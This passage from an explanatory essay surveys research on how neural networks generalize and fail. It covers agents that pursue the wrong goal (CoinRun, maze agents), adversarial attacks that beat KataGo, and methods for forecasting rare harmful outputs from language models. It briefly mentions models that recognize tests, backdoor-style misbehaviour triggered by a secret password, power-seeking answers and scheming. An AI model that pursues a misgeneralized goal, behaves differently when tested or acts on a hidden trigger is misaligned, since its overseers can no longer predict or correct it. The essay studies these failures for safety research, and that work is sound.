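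Wurgaft and colleagues derived a formula with three adjustable parameters that weighs each strategy's accuracy against its complexity. It predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions not used to set the parameters. Networks that trained on more urns shifted from memorizing to the general strategy. With an intermediate number of urns, they often learned the general strategy first and later switched to memorizing.

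These forecasts are the best evidence that knowing how a model was trained can replace knowing its mechanism. They were possible because the experimenters knew exactly how they had generated the data and could write down both candidate strategies. Nobody can list the candidate strategies for a language model trained on much of the internet.

### What finite tests leave open

The picture of the skull shows everything its network can do, but a language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Testing a sample of ordinary prompts may also be misleading, because models sometimes recognize tests. Implementation therefore matters as evidence of how a model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried.

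The parentheses networks suggest that knowing which mechanisms are possible can help people choose a test. The counting and nesting networks would both score perfectly on any number of tests resembling the training data. Someone who knew that a network might be counting would think to try sequences like "))((", and a few of these would tell the two apart without anyone examining their internals.

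Some tests are impossible to run safely, such as giving a model control of a power grid to see whether it abuses it. Evidence from inside the model would have to replace the test. Tests also cannot always reveal the mechanism behind a model's behavior, and a theorem in the section on safety cases gives conditions under which behavior provides no information about the mechanism.

The mechanism may also affect which fix works. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which Ngo co-wrote, considers a planner with one part that predicts the results of its actions and another that scores them. Better predictions should help a clumsy planner, but they could make a planner with biased scores more competent at pursuing the wrong goal. A developer who saw only a bad outcome might choose the wrong fix.

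Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that trial and error has worked well for machine learning so far and might continue to. But they point to steam engines, which practical engineers built before anyone understood thermodynamics. As engineers raised pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led to government investigations, and safety came to depend on theory. Like the example of Flint's sorting network, the comparison is strongest for systems that will be used in conditions far from those they were tested in.

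Even where tests fall short, an auditor may not need to know whether a model is a heuristic ensemble or a general algorithm. It would be more useful to learn that the delivery robots' braking depends on the color of a pedestrian's clothes. Either kind of network could have that fault, and an auditor who suspected it could confirm it with a few trials using a dummy in different coats.

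## How each kind of network fails on unfamiliar inputs

A network in wide use will eventually receive inputs that its developers never tested. In theory, a general algorithm and a heuristic ensemble should fail on these inputs in different ways. An algorithm that pursues the wrong goal should do so competently and make the same kind of mistake each time. An ensemble should make scattered mistakes when familiar conditions occur in combinations that were absent from training. Researchers have found both kinds of failure, but the kind of failure is often weak evidence of the mechanism behind it.

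### A wrong target or a new combination

*Inner Alignment*, a beginner's introduction to mesa-optimization, describes hypothetical training mazes in which the exit is a red door and the shortest route to it leads through several other red doors. The developers want a network that finds the exit. But a network could find the same route faster by exploring all paths in parallel until one reaches a red door, then starting again from that door. This would be faster than searching for the exit itself because the network could abandon all the other paths each time it reached a door.

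Suppose engineers discover that the network searches for red doors. From that one fact, they can predict its route through any new maze by finding the nearest red door themselves. If the exit is blue and a broom closet has a red door, the network will go to the closet. If the exit is also red but the closet is closer, it will go to the closet first. If the maze has no red doors, the search will find no target. These predictions also hold in mazes much larger than those in training, if the search still works there. The example is, in the essay's words, "thoroughly contrived".

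A heuristic ensemble can fail without having a wrong goal. Suppose a delivery robot adds up points from three learned rules and stops if the total is 3 or more. Legs in the road ahead add 3 points, movement at walking pace adds 2, and a flat rectangular surface subtracts 3. The robot stops for a walking pedestrian, who scores 5, and for someone standing still, who scores 3. It ignores a poster of a person, which scores 0. But someone carrying a sheet of plywood across the road scores 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, so the robot keeps going. The failure comes from how the rules combine, since each one works as it did in training.

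Thirty on-off rules allow about a billion combinations. Ten million training examples would cover less than 1 percent of them, even if every example activated a different set of rules. Many of the missing combinations will never occur in practice, and the network will handle many others correctly because the rules still add up to the right answer. It is hard to know in advance which combinations will produce errors.

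Sometimes an observer can work this out. Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, studied how small language models continue a text whose last word doesn't fit, as in "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate". They considered two simple ways to guess the next word, one based only on the last word and one based only on the words before it. A blend of the two generally came closest to the models' actual predictions:

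P(next word) ∝ P(next word | earlier words)ᵃ × P(next word | last word)ᵇ

If *a* and *b* are both ½, a word with a 10 percent chance under both guesses beats a word with 40 percent under one and 1 percent under the other. Someone who knows both rules can therefore predict much of what happens when the rules conflict. This would be far harder with thousands of rules and no list of them.

### Agents that went after the wrong thing

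The best-known example of a wrong target comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that started at the left of each level and earned a reward only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

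The agent's success rate can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 percent. The agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues repeated the original experiment and found that their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible.

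If the agent wasn't pursuing the coin, it might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" is the better description. But the critic, the part of the agent that learns to estimate how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned a different wrong target.

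Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels made failures much rarer. In the version by Shah and colleagues, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

Almost all of this is evidence about behavior. Langosco and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate mesa-optimization. A few reflexes for running right and jumping over obstacles, much like the rules of Barnett's imaginary lunar lander, might produce the same result. Another of their agents seemed to act more by reflex than by planning. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where each key opened one chest and only opened chests earned a reward. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach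 the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner, and many of these agents later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* examines the inner workings of one such agent, a network with 3.5 million weights that sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese. The researchers tried to predict its choice in mazes where the routes to the corner and the cheese diverge. Always guessing "cheese" was right 69.1 percent of the time, while a formula based on four distances was right 83.3 percent of the time. One of the four was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which affected the agent's choice even after the researchers accounted for the length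 of the path. It would not affect a planner whose only goal was to reach the cheese quickly.

The network had eleven channels, or grids of activations, that visibly tracked the cheese. Setting a single activation in one of them to a high value often drew the agent to the matching place in the maze, most reliably when that place was in the upper right. But the researchers concluded that the agent's goals were richer than "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese". The apparently simple wrong target was closer to several influences on the agent, whose strength depended on the maze's layout. Even with the formula, the researchers mispredicted one choice in six, though some of those errors may be due to chance because the agent picks its moves partly at random.

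It can also be hard to describe a target in human terms. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so it seemed to be looking for yellow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version of this task and found a stranger explanation, which they describe in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Computer images store colours as separate red, green and blue values, and yellow combines red and green. Agents that detected the line mainly by its green values seemed to prefer a green line to a yellow gem, while those that used the red values preferred the gem.

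The choice between red and green depended on the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the mazes it trains on. In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An auditor who identified one agent's target could therefore be wrong about the target of another agent that was trained the same way and did equally well on the original task.

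The researchers designed most of these mazes and levels to produce failures, but Shah and colleagues found the agent that followed a partner through colored spheres among existing systems. Another team had built it to learn by watching others. It earned rewards only for the spheres it visited itself, but it was also trained separately to predict where its partner was, which may have encouraged it to follow. With a misleading partner, it scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. The experiment did not show whether the network represented following the partner as a goal.

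Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. Gopher might have had the goal of asking at least one question, or it might have been copying the pattern of the samples, and either would explain the unnecessary question.

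### Gaps in superhuman play

The Go program KataGo contains a general algorithm by design. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a hand-written search uses these judgments to look ahead. The network learned to make these judgments by playing against itself, and the combined program is far stronger than any human player.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that did not search. It also won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough for superhuman play. Yet the attacking program lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for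 most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won most games. It won 82 percent of 50 games when KataGo used a million search steps per move, and 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. These results are the closest these experiments come to testing whether longer reasoning fixes such failures. The parallel to a language model that reasons in text is loose, because KataGo's search keeps relying on the same network to judge positions, while a language model might change its approach.

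The cause of the weakness is only partly known. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by one stone, which determined whether the ring was complete. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels at layer 26. This shows where the network starts to treat the positions differently, but not what rule it follows. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group of stones is safe, which fails on larger groups. The developer thought this might come from the network's convolutional design, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board.

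In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether the convolutional design was the cause. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program played at the level of top humans, but an attacker still beat it in 78 percent of games using a ring. The convolutional design is therefore not the cause, although both types of network may have learned some local method. *ResTNet* (2024) combined the two designs and significantly reduced an attacker's average success rate, which had been about 70 percent.

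Extra training also gave only partial protection. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using ring positions to start a small share of its practice games, and KataGo learned to beat the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games against the improved program. Tseng and colleagues repeated this with a version from May 2024, which had practiced such positions for more than twice as long. Their new attacker won 56 percent of games, even though KataGo used 65,536 steps of search per move.

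Tseng and colleagues also trained the attacker and the defender in turn for nine rounds, which left the defender harder to beat but still vulnerable. The final defender usually beat attackers from earlier rounds when it used enough search, but the last attacker won 42 percent of games against it when the defender used 65,536 steps of search. They then trained a new attacker with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defender. This attacker won 81 percent of games when the defender used 512 steps of search, but only 4 percent when the defender used 4,096.

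In *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion of these attacks, one participant said KataGo might have almost the right concept, with one or two bugs that training could remove, or it might have so many errors that someone could always find another. The later results fit neither description perfectly. Tseng and colleagues kept finding new attacks, but most of the reliable ones were variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, whereas KataGo seemed to learn about particular rings rather than rings in general. Once someone had found the first attack, people could roughly predict where the next failures would be.

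### A good map and bad directions

A network can also predict well while seeming to lack any unified model of its subject. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides between the 4,580 intersections of Manhattan. Their training data included no map, but nearly 100 percent of the turns the transformers predicted were legal, and they could usually find the shortest route.

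Legal turns are weak evidence that a network has learned the map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop disks into seven columns, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. If the columns are 1,000 spaces high, a program that chooses columns at random, without any information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

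Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes end at the same corner, the same continuations should be possible from both, and if they end at different corners, some continuation should be possible from only one. The transformers did much worse on these tests. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the transformers' directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The transformers' route planning also broke down when they were forced to take detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformers' internal maps were incoherent.

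Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the most accurate of these transformers, which had been trained on random routes, and found a very accurate map. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90 percent accuracy, whether the taxi was there. They could also edit the activations to move the taxi's encoded position to a corner next to its destination, and the transformer would then give the right turn from that corner. This worked at least once for 99.3 percent of the intersections they could test. The transformer also had a kind of compass that pointed toward the destination. When they disabled it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations.

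The bad directions came mostly from interference. The transformer packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activation space, so their representations overlap and activity for one intersection partly activates others. Usually the signal for the taxi's actual intersection is much stronger than the rest, but it weakens sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such situations made up only 0.1 percent of those in training, but 5.4 percent in the test that produced the strange map. In them, the transformer may output a turn that is legal at some other intersection but not at the taxi's. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the interference, the probability of illegal turns fell by 63 to 90 percent in the four main types of failure.

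Forced detours made the problem worse, with 25.6 percent of rides including an illegal turn, compared with 8.5 percent in the test without them. This happened because the detours kept sending the taxi away from its destination, not because any single detour confused the transformer. The taxi was more often far from its goal late in a ride, and training had included long rides and distant goals but almost never both at once. The failure resembles the one with the plywood, but this transformer had an accurate map rather than a collection of unrelated rules.

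*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers to a transformer substantially improved its performance on this task, while widening the layers made almost no difference. But the transformer that Beckmann and colleagues examined had 48 layers, the same number as in that study, and it still gave illegal directions.

### Orbits without forces

Vafa and others made a similar argument about physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on the paths of planets, and it learned to predict orbits accurately. They then trained it further on a few examples of the force on a planet at each point. If the transformer had learned something like Newton's law, under which gravity falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, it should have used these examples to predict forces correctly in new cases. Instead, the formula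 that best fitted its predictions made no physical sense.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the transformer's representations showed no sign of gravitational forces even after the model had trained on 20 billion tokens.

Despite this result, the transformer could still have a general procedure for predicting orbits rather than a bag of heuristics. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with forces, and Kepler's laws apply to every planet. A transformer that fitted ellipses would have a general procedure too, but there would be no reason to expect it to do well on questions about forces. The evidence comes from the transformer's answers after further training, much as the first conclusion about the taxi map came from directions. Finding out how the transformer predicts orbits would require examining its internals.

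### Which failures are easier to foresee, and which do more harm

Once somebody has identified a wrong target, it is easier to plan for than a new combination. Engineers who know about the red doors can predict what the network will do in every maze, and they can keep it out of buildings with red closets. But the yellow line shows that developers may misidentify a target even in a tiny maze. Gaps between familiar situations can also stay hidden for a long time. People had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool for about three years before Wang and colleagues found its weakness, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited it earlier.

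An agent with a wrong target usually does more harm than an ensemble, because it pursues that target with all its skill, as the agent with the misleading partner did. An ensemble's errors may be small and brief. The taxi transformer, for instance, often recovered from a mistaken position before it gave an illegal direction. But this is little protection if a single error can injure someone, or if an opponent is deliberately looking for inputs the ensemble handles badly.

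An experimenter can find out which problem a network has by varying the suspected target independently of everything else. In the maze example, the experimenter would place red doors, doors of other colors and exits in many different arrangements, and record the expected routes in advance. If the network searches only for red doors, the predictions should hold in mazes of every size and layout. If it relies on a heuristic ensemble, a red door's effect on the route should depend on other features, such as its apparent straight-line distance, and some arrangements should produce routes with no clear destination.

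Langosco and colleagues score such routes by comparing how probable each would be if the agent were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following fixed reactions. In a small grid, this gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 0.067 for an agent that had memorized one route and got lost from a new starting point. The score can distinguish competent pursuit of a wrong goal from a breakdown, but a set of heuristics that reliably led to the same square would score as high as a planner.

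The experimenter would therefore also need to intervene inside the network, for example by replacing its representation of "red" with one of "blue". If this redirects the network only in some layouts, other factors probably influence its behavior too, as in the network that tracked the cheese. If strengthening the existing signal corrects the errors, as it often did in the taxi transformer, the network probably had the right information but failed to use it reliably.

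## Whether internal mechanisms help to forecast failures

The maze network's behavior is easy to predict because we already know that it searches for red doors. Understanding the mechanisms of language models would make them safer in the same way if it let people predict mistakes on untested inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that fully understanding a model might allow such predictions, but calls detecting generalization failures "a significant challenge" for current methods.

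### Checking whether a model still uses its usual method

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They mainly used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, on five tasks for which the model's method was already at least partly known. For each task, they changed the inputs in two ways that should not matter to a model with a sound method. Each change made the model less accurate, and they tried to predict which of its answers were wrong.

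| Task | Original accuracy | Changes to the inputs, with the new accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a price lies within a range | 96% | Different currency symbol (91%); typos (80%) |
| Find the name that a sentence doesn't repeat | 98% | Chinese names (83%); rephrased question (71%) |
| Name the country a city is in | 90% | Prompt in another language (86%); different example cities (78%) |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 65% | New labels for the options (60%); an extra option naming a false answer (55%) |
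| Obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | 97% | Longer passages (96%); rephrased question (92%) |

Two common methods make such predictions without knowing how the model solves the task. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own answer. The other trains a probe on activations from right and wrong answers. Huang and colleagues instead used a *causal variable*, an intermediate result that the model computes and then uses to reach its answer. They tested two methods. Counterfactual simulation checks whether the model still computes this variable, and value probing measures how clearly the activations indicate one value of the variable over another.

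The price task shows how both work. Suppose the question is whether a price of 7.80 is between 5.50 and 9.20, with an unfamiliar currency symbol before each number. Earlier research had found that models answer such questions with two checks, one against the lower limit and one against the upper. Huang and colleagues located the first check's result in layers 8 to 10 and the second's in layers 11 and 12, at the whole-number part of the item's price.

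Suppose the model answers "yes" to the new question. To test the first check, the experimenters take an old question that the model answered correctly, such as whether an item for $1 costs between $2 and $6. The answer is "no" only because the price is below the lower limit. They then copy in the activations for the first check from the new question. If the model worked out that 7.80 is more than 5.50, its answer to the old question should change to "yes". They repeat this with many old questions and do the same for the second check. The more often the old answers change as expected, the more likely the new answer is to be right. If they rarely change, the model probably reached its "yes" in some other way.

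Value probing, which needs no copying, trains a classifier to find the boundary between activations that mean "above the lower limit" and those that mean "below it". If the activations for the new question lie close to this boundary, the model's comparison was unclear and its answer is less trustworthy.

Huang and colleagues evaluated every method by *AUC-ROC*, the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1.

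On price questions in the familiar format, the ordinary probe did best, scoring 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation and 0.888 for value probing. With the new currency symbol, the probe's score fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.856 and value probing 0.777. The probe had apparently learned signs of error specific to the old format. Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten changed settings and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 percent over earlier methods. Value probing was usually weaker, and in the city task it did worse than the model's own confidence after both changes.

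This is good evidence that a known mechanism can help forecast errors, but the advantage was small where people knew little about the mechanism. In the exam task, for example, they knew only how the model picks an option, not how it solves problems in law or algebra. The Harry Potter task is the closest to a safety problem, because the model has to keep withholding information. When the question in that task was rephrased, counterfactual simulation scored 0.772 and confidence scored 0.739, a difference within the margin of error.

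A method with a good AUC-ROC can also raise many false alarms. Suppose a method catches 80 percent of wrong answers but flags 20 percent of right ones. If a model gives 1,000 answers and 40 are wrong, the method will flag 32 wrong answers and 192 right ones.

### The same methods on computer code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested both methods on two other models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then judged whether each one was correct, answering only "yes" or "no". The models judged poorly, with accuracies between 57 and 74 percent when correct and incorrect programs are weighted equally, so it would be useful to know which verdicts to trust.

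The gains were smaller than in the earlier study. Campos and colleagues trained the methods on programs in one language, such as Python, and tested them on another, such as Java. For Qwen3-Coder, value probing beat the best method that ignores the mechanism by 0.04. For gpt-oss, neither method had a significant advantage. The methods also failed to transfer reliably between algorithm puzzles and practical programming tasks. When trained on the puzzles and tested on the practical tasks, they all scored below 0.5 for Qwen3-Coder, which is worse than guessing.

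Even where value probing helped, it mostly identified programming problems on which the model was an unreliable judge. It was much worse at identifying the model's mistaken verdicts on different programs for the same problem, with an AUC-ROC of about 0.62.

Campos and colleagues also found that a part of the network can control an answer without indicating whether the answer is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping a small part of the activations between two inputs produced the intended verdict more than 90 percent of the time, but value probing on the same part scored only 0.52 to 0.58. This makes sense if that part holds only the finished verdict, since a mistaken "yes" may look the same there as a correct one. To forecast errors, an auditor has to find the step where the model goes wrong, and an intervention that changes the output doesn't show that the auditor has found that step.

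### What remains when there is only an ensemble

Counterfactual simulation assumes someone has already identified a mechanism, but parts of that mechanism can be heuristics rather than a general algorithm. Llama 3 8B may compare two prices with many overlapping heuristics, much as it seems to do arithmetic. The method can still work if the results of those heuristics are combined in one place that later layers use, because experimenters can copy whatever is there.

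If the heuristics' results are combined only in the final answer, there is no intermediate variable to copy. An auditor could try to check each heuristic separately, but in the arithmetic errors that Nikankin and colleagues studied, the relevant heuristics were present and gave the correct answer too little weight. The auditor would therefore have to add up the weight behind each possible answer. The model's confidence already measures something close to this total, and confidence was one of the methods that counterfactual simulation outperformed.

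*Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) proposes a measure that may require less knowledge of the mechanism. It finds the smallest internal intervention that changes the model's answer and counts the answer as uncertain if a small intervention is enough. This could detect cases where competing heuristics are almost equally strong. It would be less useful when a strong heuristic is wrong for the input, as when a vision system confidently classifies a pedestrian behind a sheet of plywood as a wall.

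Another option is to give a forecaster general tools for reading activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested three families of such tools. AI agents predicted the behavior of Gemma-3-27B-IT, either from a transcript alone or with the tools as well. None of the three agents, which ran on Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted better with the tools, and Gemini did significantly worse with two of them. The tools also didn't help Opus predict the behavior of a second, smaller model. So access to a model's internals through these tools doesn't seem to be enough to improve forecasts.

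### Three cues that predict most words

People can predict much of a language model's ordinary behavior without looking inside it. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tried to predict the probability that models assign to words in ordinary sentences. They used three cues:

- how common the word is
- how likely it is to follow the previous four words, judging by counts in a large body of text
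- how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it.

A weighted sum of these three cues, fitted to more than 1,400 snapshots of models at different stages of training, explained up to 98 percent of the variation in the logarithms of the probabilities. The largest model had 12 billion weights.

That figure comes from early in training, when models rely most on how common a word is. The fit later worsened, though the cues still explained at least about half of the variation even in the largest models. The fit worsened most in the largest models, when they were already beating smaller ones on standard tests, so the cues probably miss much of what makes large models more capable.

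The result suggests that an ensemble of heuristics could be quite predictable on average, even if nobody has listed its rules. It does not show that the models are such ensembles. A model that worked out each next word with a general algorithm would also favor common words and familiar phrases, since these are often correct.

Being able to predict a model's average behavior is little help in predicting rare, harmful outputs. If a model gives dangerous instructions in one answer out of a million, a forecaster who always predicts a harmless answer will be right 99.9999 percent of the time and miss every dangerous one. Michaelov and colleagues also left out sentences that a classifier considered more than 10 percent likely to be toxic, so their data contained few examples of harmful text. Small errors also multiply over a long answer. If a forecast underestimates the probability of each of twenty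 words by a factor of two, it underestimates the probability of the whole sequence by a factor of about a million.

### Estimating the chance of a rare output

Some researchers therefore try to estimate the probability of a rare output directly, with methods that don't require knowing whether the model uses heuristics or a general algorithm.

Wu and Hilton (2024) made an early attempt in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers and chose output tokens that each appeared on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 random prompts. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually miss the chosen token.

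One approach, *importance sampling*, makes the rare output more common and then corrects for this. Suppose a model gives a certain output only when the prompt contains a particular rare word. A tester can include the word in prompts 1,000 times more often than normal and count each resulting output as one-thousandth of a case.

The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, records activations on ordinary prompts and estimates how often they would reach the range that produces the rare output. In the better version, Wu and Hilton split each recorded activation into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

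Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling requires finding prompts that cause the output, which can be practically impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a 256-bit code. Finding a text that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers. A model that misbehaves only when the prompt contains a secret password could pose a similar problem. Estimates based on activations might eventually help with such cases, but these experiments covered only single-token outputs and prompts made of independently chosen tokens.

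Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with commercial Claude models and asked how risk grows as people send more prompts. They measured each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior on a single try. A prompt that the model refuses a hundred times in a row may still have a small chance of succeeding. The highest elicitation probability among *n* prompts, *p*(*n*), tends to follow the pattern

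−ln *p*(*n*) ≈ *C* / *n*ᵏ

where *C* and *k* are constants that Jones and colleagues estimate from the ten riskiest prompts in a small test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts works once in 9 million tries, so that −ln *p* is 16, and the riskiest of 1,000 works once in 3,000 tries, so that −ln *p* is 8. Each tenfold increase in prompts then halves −ln *p*. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should work about once in 55 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 7.

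Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 prompts, and 86 percent of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, their method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. Their method also forecast fairly accurately how often Claude would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

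These forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, all drawn from the same source, but in real use attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. The method also needs some sign of the risk in the small sample. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret password, the ten riskiest prompts in the test may have nothing to do with that behavior, in which case the trend would not reveal it.

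*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular prompt. The method changes the model's activations to create a less safe version, samples answers from this version, and corrects for the change. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have only about a 5 percent chance of including a harmful answer. There is no guarantee of how close the estimate is.

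Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a guaranteed minimum for the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt. They treat all possible answers as a tree that branches at each token. Their program uses a direction in the model's activations associated with harmful answers to decide which branches to explore first. Whenever it reaches a harmful answer, it adds that answer's exact probability to a running total. The true probability of harm can't be lower than this total, even if the direction is a poor guide, because the total includes only harmful answers the program has found.

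This lower bound can prove that a model is capable of harm, but not that it is safe. In one test on a small Llama model, the program found harmful answers with a combined probability of about 4 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of generated text found no harmful answers, which showed with 95 percent confidence only that the probability was below about 5 percent. The true value could lie anywhere between these two limits. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million by ordinary sampling would require about 3.7 million answers in a row without a harmful one, and the result would apply to only one prompt. Both limits also depend on a reliable way to recognize harmful answers.

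### A comparison that is still missing

None of these studies compares networks that are known to work differently. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to judge sequences of parentheses. The training data, much like Wang and Murfet's, was consistent with two rules, checking the nesting and counting the symbols. Each network classified at least 99 percent of familiar sequences correctly, but the networks used different rules on new ones.

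Li and colleagues could often predict the rule from attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a transformer draws information from. In some networks, a head tracked where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones in familiar sequences. These networks usually checked the nesting in new sequences too.

The heads were useful for forecasting even when they did not carry out the rule. Li and colleagues made every head draw equally on all earlier tokens, which removed the pattern. Some networks then became worse at judging the nesting of new sequences, but others became better, so the heads had been making those networks less accurate. This complicates Huang and colleagues' finding that parts with a causal role gave the most reliable forecasts. A part that merely accompanies a rule can also be a good sign of it, but researchers need many similar networks to learn the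 connection, and the developers of a large commercial model usually have only a few.

A few of the networks judged new sequences by the first symbol alone, accepting any that began with an opening parenthesis, which nobody could have predicted from their accuracy in training. They could not have been using this rule on familiar sequences, because it gets half of the incorrect ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. An auditor who correctly explained how such a network handled its training data would still have wrongly predicted how it would handle new sequences.

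The study shows that internals can help people tell rules apart, but it does not measure whether a network with a general algorithm is easier to forecast than a heuristic ensemble. Researchers could test this by training or building two groups of networks for the same task, such as adding long numbers. One group would carry digits exactly, and the other would combine many partial rules. Both would need to be equally accurate on familiar sums. Some forecasters would see only the networks' answers, while others could also examine the internals. All of them would record their predictions for unfamiliar sums, including some chosen to cause rare errors, before anyone ran the networks on those sums.

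If the internals improved the forecasts much more for the exact adders, that would support the view that general algorithms are easier to check. If they helped equally with both groups, or with neither, the case for preferring general algorithms would have to rest on something other than forecasting. The researchers should also record how long the forecasters took to understand each network, since the time needed to certify a mechanism matters for a safety case.

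## Whether capable models fail consistently or erratically

A network's failures are easier to forecast if it fails in the same way each time. Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that more capable systems will pursue their goals more consistently. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, now a researcher at Anthropic, proposed the opposite in his *hot mess theory*, which holds that the more intelligent something is, the less its behavior fits the pursuit of any single goal. If so, capable AI would be more prone to accidents. It might also be less prone to scheming, for the reasons Carlsmith gave about messy goals.

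Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a small survey. Volunteers listed a total of 60 organisms, well-known people, organizations and AI models. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well a fixed and consistent set of goals would explain each one's behavior. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent were usually ranked as less coherent.

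The judges had similar backgrounds, knew Sohl-Dickstein personally, and disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledged that people may call clever entities incoherent because they can't follow their behavior. A crow's aims may be as consistent as a sea anemone's but harder to understand.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, had models attempt the same task many times and split their error into two parts:

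error = bias² + variance

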